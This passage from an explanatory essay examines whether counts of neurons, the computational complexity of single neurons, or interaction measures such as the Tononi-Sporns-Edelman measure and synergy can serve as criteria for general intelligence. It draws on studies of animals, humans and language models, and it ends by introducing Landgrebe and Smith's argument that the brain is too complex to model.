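Searle's argument, if sound, applies to every program regardless of its size. It therefore does not support the claim that a particular machine is too simple to be intelligent, because on Searle's view a more complex program would not understand either. The argument also leaves open what a machine can do. Searle accepted that a robot controlled by a system of beer cans could in principle imitate human behaviour exactly, and denied only that it would have a mind.

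## Birds, bees and elephants: the criterion applied to animals

A fair criterion has to apply to animals as well as machines. Animals are also the best test of the argument from neural complexity, because researchers can count an animal's neurons and observe what it can do.

### How to count the neurons in a brain

The traditional method is to cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells in small sample areas under a microscope, and multiply. This is slow and easy to get wrong, because some parts of a brain hold many times more neurons per gram than others. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a method that avoids the problem by turning the brain into soup:

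1. The researcher preserves the brain, cuts it into regions and grinds each region in detergent. As *All brains are made of this* explains, this breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each brain cell normally has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells.
2. The researcher adds a dye that makes DNA glow, shakes the liquid until it is uniform, and counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples. If a ten-millionth of a litre contains 100 nuclei, a whole litre contains a billion.
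3. The researcher adds an antibody that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons. If half of the nuclei pick it up, the litre came from tissue with 500 million neurons.

Grinding destroys the synapses, so the method cannot show how many connections the neurons had or where they went.

### Elephants and whales

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of an adult male African elephant. It weighed 4.6 kg and held 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figure. Counting all neurons would therefore give elephants a better claim to general intelligence than people, even though 97.5% of this elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and planning, had only 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in a human cortex.

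Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that cognitive ability rises with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. An elephant has about 256 billion of these neurons and a human about 85 billion. After counting the elephant's neurons, the team concluded that the cortex alone was the better guide, and suggested that the extra cerebellar neurons control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. This may well be right, but the team changed the criterion after a result that did not fit it, so the new criterion needs support from other species.

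Whales also looked at first like a counterexample to the new criterion. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, 2014) used the microscope method on ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated that the species has 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human number. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why people are cleverer than other animals.

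In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half of a minke whale's brain and doubled the neuron count. They got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier microscope study of the same species. They attribute the difference to sampling. The earlier researchers had looked at 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in frames so small that they held less than one neuron on average.

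That explanation seems incomplete. Sampling too little makes an estimate erratic but does not obviously make it four times too high, and Mortensen and colleagues' estimates for ten whales all fell between 29 and 46 billion. The lower figure is still more believable. The 2025 team's count covered the whole hemisphere, other researchers have checked the soup method against careful microscope counts, and the result was close to what the team had predicted from related land animals such as giraffes. But the team had only one whale, and they used brain weight to calculate their figure of about 3 billion for a pilot whale.

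If the lower counts are right, people have more cortical neurons than any whale or elephant. That would remove an objection to the cortical count, but it would not show that the count predicts intelligence. To show that, researchers would need good tests of what whales can do, which are very hard to run on such large animals.

### Crows and parrots

Birds are easier to test. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. A macaw's brain is about the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque monkey's is about the size of a lemon, but the macaw has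 more forebrain neurons (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*, 2016).

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,700 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
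| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | 0.001 g | just under 1 million | no cortex |

In the best-known experiment on crows and tools, in 2002, Alex Weir and colleagues at Oxford gave two New Caledonian crows a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube, with a straight wire and a hooked one. When one crow unexpectedly carried off the hooked wire, the other, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket. When later given only straight wire, she did this in nine of ten valid trials. People took this as evidence that she understood how hooks work. Researchers later saw wild crows of the same species bending their twig tools, so Betty may have been applying an old habit to a new material.

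In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested whether ravens can plan. They taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone tool, took the box away, and later offered each raven a tray holding the tool and several useless objects. They brought the box back after a further delay. The ravens usually chose the tool, kept it and used it, even when they had to wait overnight. They did about as well with a token that they could exchange for food, although ravens do not barter in the wild. Critics replied that the birds had learned in training to value the tool and the token, and might have picked them without thinking about the future.

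For general intelligence, breadth matters more than any one feat. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on a set of tasks adapted from one for primates. The tasks covered quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. By the age of four months, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orang-utans on most of them, though not on the spatial ones. Eight birds from one group are a small sample, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a 14-gram brain is too simple for flexible behaviour.

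### The case for counting forebrain neurons

Ravens' scores on a test of self-control are stronger evidence against judging intelligence by brain weight than against judging it by the number of forebrain neurons. In the test, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. Across 36 species, mostly mammals, those with larger brains tended to score better. Ravens then scored as well as great apes, although ravens' brains are a small fraction of the size. *Bird brains*, a commentary on this puzzle, suggests that neuron numbers may explain it. They explain it only partly, since a chimpanzee has 6 or 7 billion cortical neurons and a raven about 1.2 billion. But both animals get nearly everything right, so the test could not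 have revealed a difference between them.

In the wild, bird species with more neurons in the pallium are more often reported trying new foods or new ways of feeding, even after allowing for how much each species has been studied. Brain weight alone does not predict this behaviour. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* attributes that failure to big-bodied birds with "poor cognitive skills", such as ostriches and emus. That judgement may need revising, because *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports that birds from the ostrich and emu group can solve a new feeding puzzle.

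Researchers still disagree about how strongly neuron count is linked to cognition. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, published in December 2025, calls the evidence ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. If extra neurons improve cognition, they should also do so within a species. Guppies bred for larger brains fit this expectation, but a study of laboratory mice did not find the effect. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that mouse lemurs did as well on an intelligence test as monkeys with brains 200 times larger.

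### What a bee can learn

A honeybee has about 810,000 neurons according to *Arthropod spatial cognition* and 960,000 according to *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries*. Either way, a person has roughly 100,000 times as many. Bumblebees, which also have tiny brains, are good at learning from each other.

*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which bees could get sugar water by pushing a tab to turn a lid. Some worked this out alone, but those that had a trained bee to learn from became much better at it. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues made the box harder. A blue tab now blocked the red tab that turned the lid, so a bee had to push the blue one first, for no reward.

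Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. The experimenters could train bees to open the boxes only by temporarily putting sugar under the blue tab as well. They then paired each of 15 untrained bees with a trained one. Five of the 15 learned to open the box by themselves, though nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab. They had at most 13 hours with the boxes, compared with 36 or 72 for the colonies that failed.

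The bees probably did not understand the box. Some trained bees pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed through in a single movement that shifted both. All five successful learners had a squeezing partner and tended to follow close behind it, making much the same movements. The researchers suggest that following in this way linked the unrewarded step to the reward, so the learners did not need to imitate. Ten of the 15 learners had squeezing partners, so all five successes would fall among those ten about 8% of the time by chance. Even trained bees often pushed at the blocked red tab before they tried the blue one.

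The experiment does not show that bumblebees are generally intelligent. Under the measure that Dhar and colleagues propose, a system that passes some hard tasks but fails easier ones is specialised, however high its average score, and experimenters have tested bees on too few tasks to tell whether this is true of them. But the result is a reason to be cautious about saying in advance what a million neurons cannot do. Bridges and colleagues write that many people had thought only humans could learn socially what they could not discover alone.

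Some abilities need almost no neurons. Bees can tell larger quantities from smaller ones, and *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* describes computer models that do this with four simple units, or even one. The bees also seem to use a less demanding method than mammals. They inspect the items one by one, whereas a person takes in a small group at a glance.

### Location, wiring and speed

*Are bigger brains better?* (Chittka and Niven, 2009) uses insects to argue that brain size has much less to do with intelligence than people assume. Large animals need large neurons for physical reasons, and their brains contain many more copies of the same circuits. The copies add detail, precision and storage, but Chittka and Niven doubt that they produce new kinds of behaviour. Chittka told Live Science, in *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, that bigger brains might often be "bigger hard drives,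 not necessarily better processors". He and Niven think the way circuits divide up and connect may matter more than how many there are.

Much of this applies to neuron counts as well:

- **Location.** *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives 1.6 forebrain neurons for each cerebellar neuron in parrots and 0.26 in mammals. With the same total, a parrot would therefore have about three times as many forebrain neurons as a typical mammal.
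- **Wiring.** Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched input fibres than a giraffe's, so each one probably receives less information.
- **Speed.** Signals take time to travel, and small, tightly packed neurons have less distance to cover. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, list distance and signal speed, along with the number of neurons and their connections, among the things that determine what a brain can process.

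Kverková and colleagues still count neurons, mainly because nobody has the other figures for enough species. Their 251 species include a 90-kg crocodile with half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird. A neuron count is a reasonable substitute when nothing better is available, but it is not a measurement of intelligence.

Chittka and Niven may go too far in doubting that more neurons of the same kind can produce new kinds of behaviour. The human cortex has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate cortex of its weight, yet people do many things that monkeys do not. Human wiring and culture also differ from those of monkeys, so the comparison does not prove that the number of neurons is responsible, but it makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

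Some researchers have looked for the minimum complexity that intelligence requires. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, mentions that David Deamer of the University of California, Santa Cruz, calculated the "brain complexity" of several animals in a 2012 paper on thresholds for consciousness and intelligence in mammals. Such a threshold is only as reliable as the ranking of abilities used to set it. If we assume that people are more intelligent than apes and apes more intelligent than rats, almost any measure that increases in that order will yield a threshold. Ravens and bumblebees would be a better test because they were not used to set the threshold.

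### Large brains, small brains and missing tissue in people

People differ in brain size too, and psychologists can test them far more thoroughly than any animal. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher score, you would be right only about 58% of the time. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average scores. Size does seem to matter slightly, but these studies measured brain volume, not the number of neurons.

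Three unusual cases are more dramatic:

- In 1980 the journal *Science* reported on a mathematics student at Sheffield whom the paediatrician John Lorber had examined. He had an IQ of 126, but fluid filled so much of his skull that Lorber thought he had "virtually no brain".
- In 2007 French doctors described a 44-year-old civil servant, married with two children, who came to hospital with a weak leg. Scans showed a huge pocket of fluid with a thin layer of brain around it. His IQ was 75.
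- In 2015 Chinese doctors described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk only at seven, and had unsteady movements, slurred speech and a mild mental impairment, but she was married and had a child.

*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites remarkable cases as confirmation that neither brain size nor the number of neurons necessarily indicates intelligence. The cases of the two men don't establish this. Fluid that builds up slowly can squeeze and displace tissue without destroying all of it, and a scan cannot show how many neurons remain. Lorber's estimate also relied on early scans that other specialists thought were hard to interpret, and the civil servant's score was well below average.

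The woman without a cerebellum is better evidence about neuron numbers, because we know what was missing. The cerebellum normally holds about 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons, so she lived a fairly ordinary life with perhaps a fifth of the usual total. Her case is a strong counterexample to any criterion based on the number of neurons in the whole brain, but not to one based on the number in the cortex.

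### Buckner's charge of inflated human standards

All these comparisons need a standard of intelligent behaviour, and it is usually a human one. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2013 that researchers often take human performance as the standard but describe it as more rational and insightful than it really is, so animals fail by comparison with an exaggerated picture of people. He called this mistake "anthropofabulation", a combination of anthropocentrism and confabulation.

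When a chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant rival can see, sceptics object that it may not understand what the rival sees and may be reacting only to visible cues, such as where the rival's head is pointing. But people also have to rely on such cues, because they cannot see into each other's minds, so the objection holds chimpanzees to a standard that people do not meet. Buckner has since made the same criticism of comparisons between people and artificial neural networks.

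The bumblebee experiment could lead to the same mistake. No bee could work out the two-step box alone, but Bridges and colleagues point out that no human could split the atom alone, starting from scratch. We are not comparing individuals if we credit each person with what humanity has built up over centuries and each bee only with what it discovers in a few days.

The best reply is that a standard can be high and still be one that people can meet. People are often careless and rely on shortcuts, but with time and a reason to try, many can check an argument, find their own mistake and explain it to someone else. It is fair to ask whether an animal or a machine can do the same. Researchers can also test people on the same task under the same conditions, and sometimes a large gap remains. For example, most adults would presumably open the bees' box within a minute.

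This reply works when researchers have tested people. Many comparisons assume the human result, and Buckner's charge still applies to those. It also applies to the argument from neural complexity, because anyone who says how many neurons general intelligence requires has to judge what human neurons achieve. If we overrate that achievement, we may reject simpler systems for failing to do things that people cannot do either.

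## Finer measures: single neurons and patterns of interaction

Counting neurons treats them all as equal and ignores how they affect one another. Researchers have tried to address both problems by measuring how much computation a single neuron does and how the activities of many units relate to one another.

### What dendrites add

A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, thin branches that spread out from the cell body. A long, thin branch is partly cut off electrically from the others, so inputs to the same branch affect each other much more than inputs to different branches. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs as if they all arrived at the same place.

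They do this largely through the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many synapses. When a branch is at rest, magnesium ions block most of these channels. A rise in voltage drives the magnesium out, which lets in more current, which raises the voltage further. A common formula for the fraction of channels that are unblocked at a voltage of *V* millivolts is

1 / (1 + 0.28 *e*<sup>−0.062*V*</sup>)

This gives about 2% at −80 millivolts and 51% at −20. A group of synapses active together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposed measuring a neuron's complexity by how many such local surges it can produce at once without interference between them.

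Human dendrites are also unusually long. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendritic length of 11.6 mm per neuron in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, compared with 5.5 mm for the same type of neuron in rodents.

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found a new type of electrical pulse in human dendrites. They recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, focusing on layers 2 and 3, which Neuroscience News' *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power* describes as particularly thick in people. Unlike ordinary nerve impulses, which are all or nothing, the new pulses were largest when the input barely reached the threshold and shrank as the input got stronger.

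This response allows a cell to compute exclusive-or. If each of two inputs is just strong enough to trigger a pulse, either one alone produces a large pulse, but both together go well past the threshold and produce a small one. Gidon and colleagues showed in a computer model that a single dendrite could compute exclusive-or, which no single threshold unit can do.

So one biological neuron can do more than one artificial neuron. The difference is small in this case, because an artificial network needs only one extra unit to compute the same function. The experiment did not show that people's brains use their dendrites this way.

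### Training a network to imitate a neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked in 2021 how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, where pyramidal cells are the most common type of neuron. They sent random pulses to the model's synapses, recorded its voltage and output, and trained networks of various sizes to predict both, millisecond by millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a single hidden layer was enough, so those receptors accounted for nearly all of the extra depth.

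The reports of July 2026 about human neurons are based on a later paper from the same group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an earlier version, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describe the method:

1. They built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, using the shapes of real cells. Each model had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every thousandth of a millimetre of dendrite.
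2. They ran each model 12,000 times for ten seconds with random input, which they adjusted so that every cell fired about once a second.
3. They trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict in which milliseconds the cell would fire. They used 10,000 runs for training and kept 1,000 for the final test.
4. They turned the network's accuracy into a "functional complexity index", which is higher when the network does worse.

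The measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random millisecond in which it did not. The index is ½ log<sub>10</sub>(1000 × (1 − AUC)). It is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

The group's data page, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists the result for every cell:

| | Rat cells | Human cells |
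|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.2244 | 0.3803 |
| Lowest and highest index | 0.1877 and 0.2510 | 0.3146 and 0.4294 |
| Average AUC | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Milliseconds per second that outrank a typical firing, though the cell did not fire | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Even the simplest human cell scored higher than the most complex rat cell. The network's error was about twice as large on human cells as on rat cells, though it did not do very badly on either. The difference looks larger in the index than in the AUC because the index is logarithmic.

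Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to the cells' shapes and synapses. The total area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. When the researchers gave rat synapses to all 24 cells, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Human synapses made the cells more complex mainly because their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. On one branch of a human cell, the combined effect of human synapses began to rise steeply once about 35 were active together, whereas the effect of rat synapses was still increasing in proportion to their number at 50.

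The researchers acknowledge that the index depends on which network imitates the cell. But the cells' ranking stayed much the same with networks of two and seven layers, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a human cell was harder to imitate than a rat cell at every depth tested. The models may understate the complexity of human neurons, because the simulated dendrites had no active channels apart from the synapses and so could not produce the pulses that Gidon's team discovered.

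A bigger problem is that people have concluded too much from the comparison. The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, says that human neurons are capable of more complex computations than "those of other mammals", and Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition*, repeats this, but the study compared human neurons only with those of rats. Rats also have about 500 times fewer cortical neurons than people, so the comparison cannot show whether human intelligence depends more on the number of neurons or on their complexity. Ravens would be more informative, and so would chimpanzees, because, as Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026) points out, the great apes are not orders of magnitude behind us in neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest studying primates next.

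Some evidence comes from comparisons among humans. In 2018 Natalia Goriounova and colleagues examined brain tissue from a few dozen surgery patients and found that those with higher IQ scores tended to have larger dendrites. This correlation comes from a small group of people who were ill, but it does at least link the complexity of neurons to ability.

### Do complex neurons put AI far behind?

In the post, 央证公开课 argues that one human brain cell rivals a complex AI system, and that the brain has nearly 100 billion such cells. That number is at least five times too high, because the study modelled pyramidal cells from the cortex, which has only about 16 billion neurons of all types. Most of the brain's other neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which typically have about four short dendrites.

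The first claim confuses a type of network with what it can do. A "deep" neural network is one with several layers. The networks in this study have three and can only predict when one cell will fire. בליזובסקי (2026), in *כדי לחקות תא עצב אנושי יחיד נדרשת רשת עצבית עמוקה* (roughly, "Imitating a single human nerve cell requires a deep neural network"), was more careful and told readers that the finding does not prove that the single cell is the secret of intelligence.

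One can make the argument more carefully by comparing parameter counts. Judging by the size of the files on the data page, each network that imitates a neuron has about 15 million parameters. Imitating all 16 billion cortical neurons this way would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> parameters, 240,000 times as many as a language model with a trillion. Someone might conclude that AI is behind the brain by that factor.

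But this is what it takes to copy every cell in detail with one particular kind of network. The researchers did not look for the smallest network that would work, and the computer model that the network learned to imitate is already a much shorter description of each cell. The model consists of a few equations, some constants and the shape of the cell, and all the cells share most of the equations. The network needs millions of parameters because it has to learn from examples what the equations specify directly.

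Imitating a device in detail can take far more computation than doing its job. To predict the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator, a computer would have to do an enormous number of calculations for each sum, but it could work out the sum itself in one step. A person who imitates the calculator by hand uses billions of neurons and takes minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers. If the effort needed for imitation measured intelligence, the calculator would rank far above the person.

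A detailed copy of every neuron, correctly connected, would presumably be enough to reproduce what a brain can do. The computation needed to run that copy is therefore an upper limit on what general intelligence requires. The true requirement may be much lower, or it may be high if brains use their dendrites efficiently and no other method gets the same results with less computation. To show that it is high, someone would have to find abilities that depend on complex neurons and that simple units could match only in impractical numbers. Exclusive-or does not qualify, because a few simple units can compute it.

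AlphaGalileo makes the more modest suggestion that engineers could build AI from units more like biological neurons. This might well be more efficient.

### Crick's complaint

Neuroscientists objected to simple artificial neurons long before there were language models. In 1989 Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after helping discover the structure of DNA, complained in *Nature* that the neural networks then popular were not realistic models of the brain. A single unit could excite some units and inhibit others, while most real neurons do only one or the other. Backpropagation also seemed to require detailed error signals to travel back along the connections, and nobody had found such signals in the brain. Crick considered building useful machines a separate, engineering problem.

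Engineers mostly kept the simple units. Over the next decades, they greatly improved the networks by adding layers, data and computing power and finding better ways to connect the units. The networks learned to translate, write programs and hold conversations. Crick may have been right about how brains learn, but the lack of realism he criticised did not prevent these advances.

Neuroscientists took the complaint about learning more seriously. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the error signals return through fixed, random connections, an arrangement that is easier to imagine in a brain. The simple units also proved useful for studying brains. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects was good at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images, although nobody had designed it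 to match them.

Sceptics have long complained that artificial neurons are too simple, so those who make this complaint today have not necessarily changed their standard in response to recent machines.

### The Tononi-Sporns-Edelman measure

A brain whose neurons worked separately could do very little, however elaborate each neuron was. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a formula for how neurons work together in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They started from the observation that different areas of the brain specialise in different things, but the brain acts as a whole when we perceive something or move.

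The formula uses two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* *H* of a group of units is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain their state is. A unit that is on half the time, at random, has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent units of this kind have 2 bits between them. The *mutual information* of two groups is how much knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − *H*(*A* and *B* together)

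For two independent units, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If one unit always copies the other, the two together have only 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

To calculate the Tononi-Sporns-Edelman measure for *n* units, one takes every possible subset of *k* units, works out its mutual information with the rest of the system, and averages the results. One does this for each size *k* from 1 up to half of *n*, then adds the averages:

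*C* = Σ<sub>*k* = 1 to *n*/2</sub> average of *I*(subset of *k* units; all the other units)

Here are the results for four systems of four units, where each unit is on half the time:

| System | Average for single units | Average for subsets of two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two independent pairs of copies | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
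| Three independent units, and a fourth that is on when an odd number of them are on | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With two pairs of copies, each unit shares 1 bit with the rest of the system, because its copy is there. Of the six ways to choose two units, two give a complete pair, which shares nothing with the other pair. The other four give one unit from each pair, and these two units together share 2 bits with the remaining two. The average is (2 × 0 + 4 × 2) / 6 = 4/3 bits.

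The pairs score highest because they combine some integration with some independence. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the general pattern as an inverted U, with low values for units that are all independent or all synchronised and higher values in between. (The version of the formula there gives half as much weight to subsets of exactly half the units. The totals become 0, 3/2, 5/3 and 3/2, in the same order.)

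The pattern is much clearer in larger systems. For 100 units, the measure is 0 if they are independent, 50 if they are all copies of one unit, and about 854 if they form 50 independent pairs. The measure cannot be a test of intelligence, because its formula doesn't include performance on any task. A hundred lamps wired in pairs, with each pair switching on and off at random, would score about 854 without being able to do anything.

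### A measure developed with consciousness in mind

Tononi and Edelman wanted to explain consciousness, not ability. According to *Consciousness and complexity*, they needed a measure that was not based on synchronised activity alone, because large parts of the brain are active in unison during unconscious seizures and some stages of sleep. They also couldn't measure only how varied the activity was, because unconnected parts can produce varied activity too.

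In practice researchers can only estimate the measure, because the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of units. There are about 10<sup>29</sup> ways to choose 50 units out of 100. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, a brain-scanning study of people watching a film, a scrambled film and television noise, estimated it from 10,000 random divisions.

Tononi later developed another measure, Φ, based on how the parts of a system affect one another and not just on how their activity correlates. Φ is even harder to calculate. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) notes that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of units, and instead uses a simpler quantity as a reward for training a language model. The paper adds that a model with these features is not necessarily conscious.

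Consciousness and intelligence might still turn out to be related. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, hold that the two are separate in principle, but that general intelligence needs many of the features that theories associate with consciousness. They describe this part of their report as speculative and highly contested. Their co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence mentions only success at achieving goals. Even if the report is right, researchers have to establish a system's intelligence by other means before they can say whether it goes with a high value of Φ or of the 1994 measure.

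### Related measures in artificial networks

Measures of interaction have a clear advantage over counts of neurons because researchers can apply them to brains and machines in the same way. Some recent versions, however, are only loosely related to the original. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) defines the "neural complexity" of small artificial networks as the ratio between how far their connections divide into separate modules and how efficiently they link the whole network. The ratio is close to 1 when the two are balanced, so even a network that scored very low on both would count as highly complex.

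Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, adapted two measures that neuroscientists use to tell waking from unconscious brains. One tracks how long patterns of activity persist, and the other tracks how much the units' synchrony varies over time. They recorded activity in GPT-2-medium, a small language model with 345 million parameters, while it generated text. Their combined index was higher when they asked the model for proofs, plans and explanations than when they asked it to repeat a word or when they made its word choice very random.

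The index does not depend on whether the proofs were correct. It also treats a value typical of the waking human brain as ideal, which the researchers call a heuristic choice. They also found lower values when they damaged the model, but this result is harder to interpret. They damaged four of the last layers and took their recordings from earlier ones. In this type of model, later layers can affect earlier ones only by changing the words the model generates, so the lower values may have reflected a change in the text.

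A better-developed approach separates two kinds of shared information that the 1994 measure combines. In the table of four-unit systems, the copies and the odd-number system both score 2, but for opposite reasons. The copies all carry the same information, which is *redundancy*. In the odd-number system, a pattern appears only when all four units are considered together. Information available only from several parts together is *synergy*. Exclusive-or is the simplest example, since neither input alone helps predict the output but both together determine it.

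Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy and redundancy in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of these models, they studied the attention heads, which collect information from other positions in the text. They recorded how strongly each head responded as the model wrote 100-token answers, then measured synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. Synergy was strongest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the first and last layers. Earlier studies had found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with redundancy in the areas for sensation and movement, and synergy in the areas for more complex thought.

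The pattern was absent from an untrained model and appeared gradually during training. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random heads or the most redundant ones. The researchers also trained only half of the heads in a small model. Training the more synergistic half worked best with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but the choice of half made no difference when the model was trained to copy worked solutions.

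Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence. Their experiments are good evidence that it is important in these models, because they intervened on the heads instead of only observing them. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what makes a system intelligent. The researchers ranked the heads within each model, so we cannot tell from the results whether more capable models have more synergy overall. The full pattern also appeared in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and limited abilities, so the pattern is not sufficient for general intelligence. The researchers note that they reduced each head's activity to a single number and left out the layers thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge.

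They also measured synergy only between pairs. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that a full analysis is impractical for six or more units because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. Measuring only pairs is still a serious limitation, because all of the synergy in the odd-number system is among the four units together, and a study of pairs would find none.

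Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment that compared these quantities with success at a task. Groups of ten AI agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target, and learned after each round only whether their total was too high or too low. Synergy and redundancy together predicted how well a group performed, but neither did alone, because the agents needed both different roles and a common goal. This resembles the balance Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had in mind. But the result comes from one simple game, and nobody has shown that a similar score predicts how well a system performs on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

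## Landgrebe and Smith: the claim that the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, accept that mathematics can capture part of what a brain does but argue that it will never capture enough to build a generally intelligent machine. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and the second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. The philosopher Shannon Vallor praised the book's rigour in an endorsement printed by the University at Buffalo (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes a reader who chose it after looking for the best book-length case against imminent, world-dooming AI.

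The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour reliably.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
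5. Therefore nobody can engineer general intelligence.

### What they mean by "complex"

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A processor with billions of transistors is complicated, but explicit rules capture its behaviour, which makes it a "logic system". Adding parts to it would bring it no closer to a brain. This separates their argument from those that count neurons. A complex system in their sense has these properties:

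- It evolves, so new kinds of elements and behaviour can appear.
- Its elements interact in ways that depend on one another.
- Several physical forces act on it at once, which they call "force overlay".
- Energy keeps flowing through it, so it does not settle into equilibrium.
- Its parts behave differently in different contexts.
- It has no stable "phase space", the set of all the states it could be in.

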